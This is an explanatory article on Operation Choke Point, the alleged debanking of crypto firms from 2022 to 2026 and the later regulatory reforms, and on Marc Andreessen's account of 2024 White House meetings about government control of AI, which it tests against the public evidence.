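# Operation Choke Point, crypto debanking and Marc Andreessen's claim of a government plan to control AI

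## The original Operation Choke Point, 2013 to 2017

Marc Andreessen is an American investor who co-founded the browser company Netscape and, in 2009, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On Joe Rogan's podcast on 26 November 2024, he claimed that Biden administration officials had cut founders of cryptocurrency firms off from banks, much as the Obama administration had treated other trades under Operation Choke Point. He also claimed that officials planned to control artificial intelligence (AI) through a few large companies. The first claim concerns debanking, which is when a bank closes or refuses an account for any reason. It is usually harder to establish that government pressure caused a particular closure than that the closure happened. Both claims assume that officials can steer private firms through requests, warnings and hints, without a formal order.

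Operation Choke Point was a US Justice Department initiative, begun by 2013 and ended in 2017, that pursued consumer fraud through the banks and payment processors serving suspect merchants. Its stated aim was unrelated to disfavoured industries. Understanding how it came to reach lawful businesses requires knowing how banks and their examiners ordinarily deal with each other.

### Bank supervision and reputational risk

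Federal agencies examine American banks regularly, mostly in confidence. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examines many small banks and was the main federal supervisor of 4,138 banks at the end of 2014. Its examiners review a bank's finances, management and compliance with consumer law, and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015), a report by the FDIC Office of Inspector General, describes what examiners can do about a problem. They usually start with a written recommendation or "moral suasion", which means persuading the bank to act. The FDIC's policies did not define the term. If that first step fails, examiners can ask the bank's board to sign a memorandum of understanding. After that, the FDIC can issue cease-and-desist orders, impose fines and remove individual bankers.

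A banker has good reason to treat the mildest of these steps as if it were the most severe, because the agency whose examiner makes the remark also sets the bank's rating, decides how closely to look next time and reviews applications to open branches or enter new lines of business. Refusing can have serious consequences. Three banks kept offering loans against customers' expected tax refunds after the FDIC had asked them for plans to stop. In 2011 the agency sent hundreds of examiners on a simultaneous, unannounced review of 250 tax preparers in 36 states to gather evidence against one of the banks. All three had stopped offering the loans by April 2012. The FDIC had drafted a policy statement on such loans in 2010 but never finished it.

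Reputational risk is the risk that bad publicity about a customer harms the bank. Examiners long used it as a ground for criticism, alongside credit risk and legal risk. The idea is reasonable enough, since banks depend on public confidence. But examiners can estimate the harm from bad loans much more easily than the harm from bad publicity, and a customer can create reputational risk just by being in a business that many people, including officials, dislike.

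### Subpoenas and the theory of liability

In November 2012 lawyers in the Justice Department's Consumer Protection Branch proposed targeting a link in the payment chain. A merchant who cannot easily get direct access to the banking system can hire a third-party payment processor. The processor uses its own bank account to pull money from consumers' accounts over the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries direct debits. One processor may serve hundreds or thousands of merchants, and the bank knows little about them. Dishonest merchants gained access to the banking system this way, so pressure on the bank could stop many of them at once. *Lawmakers Throw Light on Secretive 'Operation Choke Point'*, in The Daily Signal, repeats an unnamed Justice official's remark to the Wall Street Journal that the intent was "choking them off from the very air they need to survive".

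The operation's planners expected banks to react before anyone sued them. *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), a House Oversight Committee staff report issued under Republican chairman Darrell Issa, quotes the original proposal's prediction that banks would be "sensitive" to the risk of a federal investigation and would "scrutinize immediately" their relationships with processors. Between February and August 2013, the Justice Department sent 60 subpoenas, 20 of them to FDIC-supervised banks.

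The department based its legal authority on Section 951 of the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which Congress passed after the savings and loan crisis. The section lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties for mail or wire fraud "affecting a federally insured financial institution" and issue subpoenas without a judge's approval. The department argued that a merchant who debits consumers' accounts by deception commits wire fraud, and that this fraud "affects" the bank that processes the debits by exposing it to risks, including reputational risk. If the bank knew of the fraud or deliberately ignored it, the department argued, the bank took part in it and owed the penalty, even though it was also the institution affected.

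Justice Department officials acknowledged in an internal memorandum that Congress had not designed the section principally for consumer fraud, and that the banks under investigation had suffered no actual losses. The House committee's staff thought the department had turned a law for protecting banks against the banks themselves. The department's Office of Professional Responsibility disagreed, in an anonymised summary in its *Fiscal Year 2015 Annual Report* that matches the operation. It concluded that the "great weight" of legal authority allowed FIRREA cases where a bank had raised its own risk by joining in or facilitating a fraud. It found further support in the settlements and consent judgments that had ended the department's cases, though these are weaker evidence because a bank that settles has stopped contesting the law.

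### Four Oaks Bank

The first bank the department sued was Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina. It had about 14 offices and 195 employees, according to the Justice Department's complaint (2014), and $820 million in assets, according to American Banker's *Judge OKs Settlement Between Justice Department, Four Oaks Bank*. The bank had let one Texas processor make more than 9.8 million debits, worth over $2.4 billion, according to *United States Attorney Announces Settlement With Bank Accused Of Consumer Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of North Carolina. The bank earned a little over $850,000 in fees for this.

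Courthouse News, citing the complaint, reported that about 97% of the processor's merchants at the bank were internet payday lenders. A payday loan is a small, unsecured loan that the borrower promises to repay out of the next paycheck. Prosecutors said the annual interest on online loans often ran from 400% to 1,800%, far above what most states' usury laws allow. The word "lawful" is ambiguous throughout the dispute because payday lending was legal in some states but not in others, and an internet lender could reach borrowers in all of them.

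The case against the bank depended on warnings it had received, since high interest is not in itself fraud. The Justice Department said in *Holding Accountable Financial Institutions that Knowingly Participate in Consumer Fraud* that the bank had received hundreds of notices from other banks whose customers denied authorising a debit. At least 13 merchants had more than 30% of their attempted debits returned or charged back, over twenty times the national average, and one had more than 70%. Some returns only mean that the borrower's account was empty, but the notices of unauthorised debits are harder to explain innocently.

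Four Oaks agreed to settle a day after it was sued. It paid a $1 million penalty and forfeited another $200,000, and its lawyer stressed that it admitted no facts or wrongdoing, according to WRAL's *Four Oaks Bank agrees to $1M fine to settle DOJ suit*. A judge approved the deal on 25 April 2014. The order permanently barred the bank from serving any processor whose merchants bank regulators had determined to be high-risk, unless it investigated them first and kept monitoring them. Other banks' lawyers could infer from that clause that a regulator's label for a type of customer now had consequences in court.

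### The list of "high-risk" merchants

The FDIC had already published such labels. In the summer of 2011, an article on payment processors in its journal *Supervisory Insights* listed 30 types of merchant associated with high-risk activity. The list included payday loans, firearms, ammunition, tobacco, pornography, coin dealers and dating services, along with Ponzi schemes and racist materials. The journal was not official guidance, but FDIC guidance of January 2012 had a shorter list in a footnote, which also included payday loans, pornography and online firearms sales. Justice Department lawyers enclosed that guidance with many of their subpoenas. They told the inspector general that they meant only to explain the risks and help banks find the right documents, but banks still received a federal fraud subpoena together with a list that included several legal trades.

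The FDIC did not invent the categories. Its Office of Inspector General checked the policies of six payment companies, including Visa, MasterCard and PayPal, and found that all but two of the 30 types, coin dealers and government grants, were treated as high-risk or refused outright by at least one of them. The FDIC's aims for the list are more contentious. The House Oversight Committee's second staff report, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014), concluded from internal documents that FDIC officials wanted the list to influence banks' business decisions and had discussed how to make sure bankers would "get the message". The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014, saying that it had led to misunderstandings.

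### What the official reviews found

The strongest evidence of the Justice Department's aims is in the 853 pages of internal documents it gave the House Oversight Committee. In a September 2013 status report, officials wrote that many banks had stopped processing payments for internet payday lenders, and called this a "significant accomplishment". They recognised that legitimate lenders might have lost their banks too, but wrote that this should not change their plans and that such lenders could persuade the banks themselves. An October 2013 email shows that the department's settlement proposals had included "specific bans" on business with whole categories of firm, and mentions payday lenders, debt relief companies and credit repair companies.

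The committee's staff also printed letters from banks telling customers that their accounts would be closed. Bank of America cited "current regulatory trends", and Hancock Bank cited the "heightened scrutiny" that its regulators required for money service businesses. None of the four letters quoted mentions Operation Choke Point, although the staff wrote that the banks had explicitly attributed the closures to it. Bank of Hawaii gave the cost of servicing the account as its main reason. The letters are good evidence that supervision in general influenced these decisions, but weaker evidence about the Justice Department's role.

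The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility cleared the lawyers of misconduct. It found that relatively few of the subpoenas concerned a particular category of lawful business, and that the lawyers had specific evidence of consumer fraud for each one that did. But its July 2015 letter to Congress also noted negative opinions of payday lenders among the staff, according to American Banker, and The Daily Signal quoted it as saying they were "clearly pleased" by the effect on the industry. The House report and the internal review are easier to reconcile than the politics around them would suggest, because they address different questions. A lawyer can have sound grounds for every subpoena and still not regret that banks drop honest lenders along with dishonest ones. The office also found no evidence of an effort to pressure banks improperly into dropping specific lawful enterprises.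 That finding is hard to reconcile with the email about bans, although the order against Four Oaks did not impose one.

Two FDIC staff attorneys spent about 50 hours in total on the operation, and the FDIC Office of Inspector General judged the agency's involvement "inconsequential". But the office also found that the FDIC had separately been pressing banks over payday lending for years. By August 2006, it had induced the last 11 payday-lending banks it supervised to stop making the loans. Some officials then turned their attention to banks that only processed payments for payday lenders.

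In one case from the Chicago region, an examiner noticed in October 2012 that a bank had an unusual number of returned debits, nearly all from one payday lender. A visit in December found reasonable fraud controls, with some weaknesses to correct. In February 2013 an FDIC supervisor told the bank's chief executive that the main concern was reputational risk, and pointed to the lender's "F" rating from the Better Business Bureau. The regional office then wrote to the board that it generally considered business connected with payday lending "unacceptable for an insured depository institution". The bank hired a consultant, who saw no significant risk, but it gave in that June. The supervisor reported the success to a colleague and added that "from a legal perspective we don't have much of a position, if any".

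Nobody at the FDIC told the regional director that his letter had departed from written policy until Operation Choke Point was in the news. He said he had believed senior management disfavoured such business, and three of the six regional directors described the same impression. The inspector general concluded that the officials under review had acted on this common understanding rather than on personal agendas. However, one of those officials, a former Atlanta director, had written to a superior that he "literally cannot stand pay day lending".

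The auditors identified only three banks where officials had raised concerns about payment processing for payday lenders. *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing "High-Risk List" Merchants* (Wainstein, 2020), a law firm's assessment for the FDIC, gives reasons to treat that number as a minimum. The auditors had searched more than 423,000 emails with Outlook's ordinary search box, and their report lacked relevant emails that later surfaced in court. Moral suasion also happens mostly in conversation, and the FDIC kept few records of its examiners' conversations with banks.

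The evidence is much thinner for the other trades on the list. The House report describes a Miami gun dealer whose bank dropped his online business because of its "industry", but the bank's message, as quoted, does not mention a regulator. The inspector general's staff examined 23 banks, interviewed executives at 19, and found no FDIC pressure over any listed merchant except payday lenders. The sample was not random, so this does not rule out cases at other banks. Of the 18 banks whose executives knew of the 2011 article, four had taken it as discouraging them from serving the merchants it named.

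### The end of the operation and its measured effects

In January 2015 the FDIC told its staff that any recommendation to close a customer's deposit account had to be in writing, have a regional director's approval and rest on more than reputational risk. The Justice Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced the end of the operation on 17 August 2017. The payday lender Advance America and a trade association had sued the FDIC and the other federal bank regulators in June 2014, and a federal judge let the case go forward in September 2015, as The Green Sheet reported. The FDIC did not settle until May 2019. In a statement that Wainstein quotes, it acknowledged that certain employees had acted inconsistently with its policies on payday lenders, and it promised more training for examiners. The settlement did not resolve whether the pressure had been unconstitutional.

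Some lenders lost their banks. When Deloitte surveyed members of a trade group for payday lenders and check cashers, they reported that 14 of 61 banking relationships had ended since November 2013. In *Defunding Controversial Industries*, Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied whether such losses hurt the firms, using records of individual loans that banks report to their supervisors. They compared banks that the operation had targeted with banks it had not, and followed the affected firms' borrowing from both. The targeted banks cut their lending to these firms and ended relationships with them, but most of the firms replaced all of the lost credit at other banks. An earlier version of the paper reported that the new loans came on similar terms and that the firms' overall performance and investment did not change.

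The study measures borrowing, but the operation targeted payments, and a payday lender that has replaced its credit line still needs a bank to process debits from its customers. The documents show that officials pressed banks to drop a business that was lawful in many states and that some banks did so, but not that any lawful industry lost all access to banking. The researchers think the availability of other banks limited the effect of the pressure, and told the University of Rochester that such pressure fails unless it is broad and coordinated.

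## Crypto firms and their banks, 2022 to 2026

Early in 2023, people in the crypto industry began to say that officials were cutting them off from banks, and they named the alleged campaign "Operation Choke Point 2.0". Trump administration officials adopted the name in 2025. Andreessen gave the allegation its largest audience when he told Rogan, "We've had like 30 founders debanked in the last four years." He described a16z as the biggest investor in crypto start-ups and said the closures were one reason he and his partners had supported Donald Trump.

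### What Andreessen told Rogan

Nic Carter's *Marc Andreessen and the CFPB* (2024) includes a transcript of the exchange. Andreessen said that officials pressure a bank into closing an account and can then say that a private company made the choice. He called this "a privatized sanctions regime" that lets bureaucrats treat Americans as the United States treats Iran. He did not name any bank that had dropped one of the 30 founders, or any official who had asked it to. He said such cases leave "no fingerprints", but he was sure of the cause because "we know that these banks get phone calls".

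The comparison with sanctions is partly right. A founder whose bank closes an account without explanation has nobody to appeal to, whereas a person on the US sanctions list can see the listing and petition to come off it. But sanctions bind every American bank by law, so a sanctioned person would have no use for applying elsewhere. Andreessen said his founders kept applying to other banks in the hope that one would eventually accept them.

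Andreessen blamed only one agency by name for debanking, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to protect the customers of financial firms. He called it Senator Elizabeth Warren's "personal agency". The CFPB was a poor choice of culprit, because it had argued in an August 2024 court filing that debanking religious conservatives was a form of discrimination, and its director, Rohit Chopra, had spoken that June against payment companies that shut people out for their views. In *Congratulations On Your Independent, Alternative Media, You Disgruntled Consumers*, the journalist Jesse Singal (2024) quoted this correction from the writer Helaine Olen and suspected a business grudge. In 2021 the CFPB had shut down LendUp, an online lender that a16z had backed, after penalising it several times for offences that included lying to customers.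 In 2024 it announced payments of nearly $40 million to 118,101 of LendUp's borrowers.

Carter, who runs a crypto venture fund, defended Andreessen but conceded that Andreessen had overstated the CFPB's role. Carter found no settlements about arbitrary account closures among the bureau's 30 largest or its 50 most recent, so the CFPB had criticised debanking without yet punishing anyone for it. Chopra also had a seat on the FDIC's board. Carter thought Andreessen's financial motive was irrelevant to whether the pressure was real. That is logically sound, but the motive still matters in deciding how far to trust a figure that only Andreessen can check. Andreessen retreated a little on Twitter, writing that he would be "delighted" if the CFPB was fighting debanking but had never heard "any whiff" of it.

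Andreessen was also wrong about "politically exposed persons". He told Rogan that regulators require banks to expel anyone with this label, and that people on the left do not receive it. The term comes from anti-corruption rules, under which banks check senior officials and their families more closely because of the risk of bribery. American regulators said in August 2020 that they use it for foreign officials, not American ones. Carter agreed that the label leads to extra checks, not automatic expulsion. Andreessen used it to explain why a bank had dropped an a16z employee with "crypto" in his job title. The bank may well have closed that account, but no rule on politically exposed persons required it to.

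### The regulators' notices

Carter put more of the blame on the three agencies that supervise banks for safety: the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Each issued written instructions on crypto. In 2021 the OCC told the national banks it oversees not to start certain crypto activities, such as holding coins for customers, until its staff had confirmed in writing that they did not object. On 7 April 2022 the FDIC told its banks to notify it of any current or planned crypto activity. The Federal Reserve issued a similar instruction on 16 August.

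The FDIC issued its notice in April 2022, a month before the cryptocurrencies Terra and Luna collapsed. Molly White's *The crypto industry's debanking smokescreen* (2025), the most careful critique of the industry's case, mistakenly places the notice shortly after the collapse. The order matters to the argument about motive, because the crash of 2022 can explain why regulators became stricter but not why they began asking banks about crypto.

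In January 2023, after the crypto exchange FTX had also failed, the three agencies issued a joint statement on crypto risks. They wrote that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any type of customer. They also warned about stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. If holders rushed to cash in a stablecoin, its issuer would have to withdraw its reserves from the bank holding them. A second joint statement covered that risk in more detail. Later in January the Federal Reserve went further, saying that a bank that issued tokens on an open network was "highly likely" to be acting unsafely. In August 2023 it began requiring banks to get its written non-objection before doing stablecoin business.

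Jonathan Gould, then a partner at the law firm Jones Day, made the strongest argument for treating such papers as pressure when he testified to a House subcommittee in March 2023. He said that banks rarely challenge or disregard guidance, even though it does not technically bind them. He also complained that the new guidance focused on risks without showing banks an acceptable way to do crypto business. The FDIC's earlier success in pressing banks over payday lending supports his argument.

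Some internal papers suggest the same thing. *Operation Choke Point 2.0* (2025), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, quotes regulators' staff as preferring "to avoid new rules or issuing wholesale new guidance unless absolutely necessary". According to the report, they also noted that they could limit a particular bank's activities through charter conditions, enforcement and "other means". The report cites these papers only as documents "on file", so outsiders cannot read the quotations in context.

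### The pause letters and the 175 documents

In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent pause letters to about 24 banks. The letters became public after History Associates, a consultancy working for America's largest crypto exchange, Coinbase, sued the FDIC for records in June 2024. The agency released 23 heavily redacted letters that December, then fuller versions and two more letters in January 2025.

A pause letter asked the bank to hold off on a crypto product until the FDIC had reviewed it. Meanwhile, the bank had to answer dozens of written questions and send documents, and in some cases examiners visited. In one letter quoted by the committee's staff, the FDIC's main concern was that customers would misunderstand the bank's role in a crypto transaction, mistake coins for deposits, or believe that federal insurance covered the coins. White points out that customers of several crypto companies that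 failed in 2022 had made that mistake about insurance.

These letters concern what a bank may sell. A bank that lets people buy bitcoin in its app, or puts a bitcoin machine in its lobby, is entering a new line of business, which supervisors routinely review. Closing a crypto company's ordinary dollar account is different, because it may leave the company unable to pay its staff or rent. Banking Dive reported that the FDIC had not expressly ordered banks to stop serving crypto firms. Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, said the same letters showed "a coordinated effort to stop a wide variety of crypto activity". These two accounts disagree less than they seem to, since most of the activity in question was the banks' own.

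The distinction is not always clear. A bank that sells crypto often relies on a crypto company to run the service, so that company loses business when the bank pauses the service. Some banks also asked the FDIC whether the notification requirement covered ordinary accounts for crypto companies, and one FDIC employee had to ask another office.

On 5 February 2025, the morning of a Senate hearing on debanking, the FDIC released 175 documents totalling nearly 800 pages. Travis Hill, whom Trump had made acting chairman, said they showed that the agency had almost always resisted banks' plans for crypto and blockchain products, by repeatedly requesting information, not replying for months or telling banks to stop. The "vast majority of banks simply stopped trying", he said. Hill was describing products that banks wanted to offer, so even his reading does not establish that the FDIC had crypto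 companies' accounts closed.

White searched the release specifically for that evidence. In several letters, the FDIC told banks that ordinary accounts and loans for crypto companies fell outside the notification requirement. That advice would be odd if the agency were trying to get those accounts closed. At one meeting about crypto customers who handled a lot of cash, an FDIC official said, "we are not asking the bank to exit these relationships". In another case, a banker worried that the FDIC had decided that serving a bitcoin machine operator was "not ok". Officials replied that they wanted more checks on the customer and that the bank's board should decide. A few banks did report closing crypto accounts, apparently on their own judgment.

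The exchange about bitcoin machines is the most useful of these, and it supports both sides. The official said the right thing, but earlier dealings had left the banker with the impression that the FDIC wanted the customer gone. The released documents can't show how often that happened, because the FDIC redacted many passages and examiners do much of their persuading in conversation. White accepts that pressure can exist without a written order. But she notes that officials friendly to the industry have controlled the agencies and their files since January 2025, and she would have expected firmer proof if it existed. The House committee's staff had reviewed thousands of pages by the end of 2025, and their report quotes no instruction from a regulator to close a crypto company's account.

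### The count of 30

The same staff report, published on 1 December 2025, blames regulators for "the debanking of at least 30 entities and individuals" in crypto. Its only source for that number is Andreessen's interview with Rogan. Andreessen was talking about founders known to his firm, in a passage about technology start-ups generally, but the staff described them as people and companies in the crypto business. The law firm Orrick then repeated the figure as the committee's own finding in *House Financial Services Committee Republicans release report on digital asset debanking* (2025), so the figure in all three sources comes from Andreessen's estimate.

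The industry has better evidence than this number. In Fortune, Carter and Campbell (2024) named four well-known crypto figures who had told similar stories after the interview, including Jesse Powell of the exchange Kraken and Tyler Winklevoss of Gemini. Two executives gave details to Congress. Nathan McCauley of Anchorage Digital, which holds crypto for institutions, testified that in June 2023 his company's bank of two years gave 30 days' notice that it was closing the company's account. The bank was "not comfortable" with transactions by Anchorage's crypto clients. Anchorage later laid off a fifth of its staff. Fred Thiel of the bitcoin-mining company Marathon Digital said that a new bank approved the company and took its $70 million deposit, then told it six days later that the bank no longer served crypto firms.

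Austin Campbell, Carter's co-author and also a witness before the House committee, described a survey by a trade body for investment managers in which about two thirds of the crypto funds had trouble getting banking services and almost none of the traditional funds did. That is good evidence that banks treated crypto funds as a class, but the survey, as he described it, did not establish why. In the committee's quotations, neither McCauley nor Thiel reported that a bank had mentioned a regulator.

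### Other reasons to close an account

Banks had their own reasons to be wary of crypto firms. FTX and the lender Celsius failed in 2022, during a crash that cost investors about $2 trillion, according to Representative Rashida Tlaib at the House hearing. In March 2023 Silvergate, the bank most dependent on crypto firms, announced that it would wind down, and regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank within days. These events showed banks the danger of depositors from one volatile industry withdrawing their money together.

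People disagree about how much crypto contributed to Signature's failure. Adrienne Harris, who headed New York's financial regulator at the time, told Congress that crypto customers had withdrawn money roughly in proportion to their share of deposits. Carter believes officials forced Silvergate out of business and had secretly capped crypto deposits at 15% of a bank's total. If he is right about the cap, it would be much stronger evidence of pressure on accounts than the pause letters, since a bank at its limit would have to turn crypto companies away. The evidence for the cap still comes mainly from his own reporting.

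The bank failures also directly caused some of the account closures. Marathon needed a new bank because Signature had collapsed. Thiel said crypto accounts were not "allowed" to move to Flagstar, which took over most of Signature's deposits. But the FDIC said at the time that Flagstar's bid had not included those accounts.

Banks often close accounts without giving a reason, which makes customers suspicious, but money-laundering law explains much of this silence. A bank that sees signs of crime must file a suspicious activity report, and it is illegal for the bank to tell the customer about it. An innocent customer therefore cannot tell whether the bank closed the account because of such a report or because an examiner hinted that it should. White adds that banks also have a commercial motive for closing accounts. When thieves or fraudsters take someone's crypto and the crypto company refuses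 a refund, the victim often tries to recover the money through a bank, which bears the cost of the claim.

Other bank customers, like the crypto founders, got no explanation. Warren brought to the Senate hearing an analysis of thousands of complaints to the CFPB from people who had lost their accounts without a reason or a chance to appeal. Democrats at the hearings also spoke of Muslim Americans and of immigrants who send money abroad.

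None of this rules out official pressure, and some of it is hard to separate from pressure, because a bank that fears money-laundering penalties partly fears its examiner. The public evidence indicates that regulators discouraged banks from offering crypto products, and that many banks avoided crypto companies at a time when doing so was also prudent. It does not support Andreessen's account of officials choosing which founders to cut off.

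### What the Constitution forbids

Andreessen told Rogan that no constitutional amendment stops the government from debanking people. He also guessed that the Supreme Court would rule this kind of pressure illegal in about five years. The Court had decided a closely related case, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, on 30 May 2024, six months before he spoke. The NRA had sued Maria Vullo, New York's former chief financial regulator. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, she had urged insurers and banks to weigh the reputational risk of dealing with gun-rights groups. The NRA alleged that she had also offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring such groups.

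All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not coerce a private company in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A bank examiner nearly always has power over the bank, so disputes would tend to be about the other three factors.

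Andreessen said that a bank had dropped David Horowitz, a conservative writer and the father of his partner Ben Horowitz, for "having the wrong politics". If an official had demanded this, the *Vullo* ruling would apply directly. A start-up that loses its bank because it trades coins has a harder case, because its complaint is about its business, not its opinions. It would probably have to argue that officials denied it due process, as Andreessen suggested, or made rules without following the required procedure. Even a good speech claim may not win damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo herself was immune from damages because earlier cases had not clearly settled the law when she acted.

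### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration withdrew most of the Biden-era guidance within months. In March 2025 the OCC and the FDIC ended their requirements for prior approval and notification, and the Federal Reserve did the same in April. All three agencies also withdrew the 2023 joint statements. On 7 August Trump signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". According to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*, the order directs regulators to identify banks with past or present policies that encouraged debanking over political or religious beliefs or lawful business.

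The OCC examined the nine largest national banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citibank. It published *Preliminary Findings from the OCC's Review of Large Banks' Debanking Activities* in December 2025 and its full report on 14 October 2026. According to the agency's summary, which Newsroom America carried as *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), all nine had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that "may have led" to customers losing services over their beliefs or lawful business. The restricted industries included oil and gas exploration, coal and firearms.

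Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, went further than that summary and called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated. Gould is the lawyer who testified in 2023 that regulators were discouraging banks from serving crypto firms, and he had also endorsed the House committee's report in an OCC statement (2025). Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reported that specialists saw political motives in the findings and considered reputational risk very real. The review is also weak support for blaming Biden's officials in particular, since it concerns the banks' own policies and covers a period that includes parts of both Trump presidencies.

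The most lasting change may be to regulators' use of reputational risk. On 7 April 2026 the FDIC and the OCC issued a final rule that bars their examiners from criticising a bank, formally or informally, on the basis of reputational risk (FDIC, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). The rule took effect on 9 June. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) reported that the agencies acted because reputational risk had not proved useful for predicting bank failures. The Federal Reserve had stopped using the concept in examinations in June 2025 and proposed its own binding rule in February 2026, but had not completed it when the other two agencies issued theirs. In June 2026 the agencies removed further references to reputational risk from their shared documents.

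The rule restrains regulators who want a bank to drop a customer, but it does little for a bank whose regulator wants it to keep one. Since September 2025 the OCC has considered a bank's record on debanking when deciding on its licence applications and rating its service to local communities. A bank that would rather drop a risky client now has to consider how doing so could affect those decisions.

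## The 2024 AI meetings and what Andreessen says he was told

Andreessen also told Rogan that Biden officials planned to control AI through a few large firms. He bases this claim on meetings that he and his partner Ben Horowitz attended in Washington in May 2024. As with the alleged phone calls to banks, the public evidence is mostly testimony, but this time both witnesses were present. They have told the story on at least five occasions, so their versions can be compared.

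### The accounts from July 2024 to January 2025

The earliest version came about two months after the meetings, in a podcast that a16z released on 16 July 2024 to explain why its founders were backing Trump. They said they had met officials including Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes long passages of the podcast, but the founders do not attribute any remark about AI to these three officials in those passages. Horowitz said that people in the "inner core of the White House" thought they knew that start-ups would not be important and "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". He thought they were wrong about the technology and said they had apparently never heard of distillation,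 in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one to give it some of the large model's ability at much lower cost.

In the same podcast, Andreessen warned of "an OPEC of AI", a cartel like that of the oil-exporting countries. According to Fortune, he was describing the effect of Biden's executive order on AI and was unsure of the motive, asking whether officials failed to understand what they were doing or were "doing this deliberately to put a cartel in place". The question may have been rhetorical, but it is an odd one to ask if officials had told him two months earlier that they intended to do that. He also gave a different main reason for turning to Trump, a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets not yet sold), which he called "the final straw".

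Andreessen told Rogan a much stronger version of the story that November, after Trump had won the election. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, a sympathetic column, quotes him as saying that officials said "don't even start startups" and that there would be two or three companies, "and we're just gonna control them". He did not name anyone. When Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" The column also quotes him calling the plan "government regulatory capture", a term for regulation that comes to serve the established firms it is meant to restrain. In the transcript on the blog Inside Analysis, he introduced the officials' plan as "basically just full government control", which sounds more like his summary than a quotation of the officials.

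In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the meetings had been "absolutely horrifying" and had left him "very scared", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He described young staff as "radicalized" and "out for blood". He said officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups because the government would not allow them to exist. Instead, he said, the government would wrap two or three big companies in a "government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they did. Andreessen said he was paraphrasing the officials, so "government cocoon" is his own phrase, though people have often attributed it to them. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, from Weiss's publication The Free Press, disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in the publication.

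Andreessen gave the most detailed version in an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, published on 17 January 2025 and excerpted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. He now said that he and Horowitz had met "very senior people in the White House", whom he again did not name. He recited their answer at length as if quoting it, including the sentence "There will be no start-ups." He said they had described this as the agenda for the rest of Biden's term and for a second one.

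Douthat had asked what it meant to "kill A.I.", given that the administration said it wanted America to lead the world in it. Andreessen began his answer with crypto and debanking, where he said he had seen "the beginnings of what we thought was going to be applied to A.I." An investor with his experience could reasonably fear that. It also means that he went into the meetings expecting a campaign against his industry, and may have interpreted the officials' remarks accordingly.

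### The remark about nuclear physics

In the best-attested part of the story, Andreessen and Horowitz argued that AI is mathematics, so regulating models means regulating mathematics, and an official replied that the government had classified physics before. In July 2024 Andreessen gave what he called a "verbatim" account of the reply, in which officials said they had made whole areas of physics state secrets and would do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". But in the version he gave Douthat, they said they would do it "if we need to".

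Horowitz's version is milder than Andreessen's. AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, asked him about the episode in February 2026. Horowitz said that he had raised the point about mathematics himself and that one official answered, "Yes, we can do that." The official added that the government had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that work was still secret. Horowitz was shocked, and both men clearly remember an official treating the idea as possible. But the official was replying to a challenge, and saying that the government could classify some mathematics is very different from announcing a plan to do so. AWG asked only about classification, so it means little that Horowitz did not mention start-ups.

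The US government did restrict nuclear physics, but less broadly than Andreessen's wording suggests. In 1940 American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission so that Germany would not learn from them, and the wartime bomb project then put the work under military secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as anyone works it out, even a private person with no government contract. Officials released much of the reactor science in the 1950s, while some research on laser fusion stayed secret into the 1990s. University physicists kept publishing research on the atomic nucleus throughout this period.

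Horowitz wondered whether secrecy explains why fundamental physics has, in his view, made so little progress since Einstein and von Neumann, though he admitted he did not know what the government had classified. His stronger objection is the practical one that secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from obtaining the design of the bomb through spies.

An official who said "we can do that" about AI was also probably overstating the government's powers. The general classification rules, in President Obama's Executive Order 13526, apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they do not cover mathematics that a start-up or university works out for itself. To make AI research "born secret", Congress would have had to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act, and courts would have had to decide whether applying it to published work violated the First Amendment.

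### Threat or prediction

On Rogan's podcast, Andreessen attributed two statements to officials, one straight after the other, as though they made the same point. "There's just no way that they can succeed" is a prediction about start-ups, but "There's no way that we're going to permit that to happen" is a threat against them. The dispute is largely about which of the two he heard.

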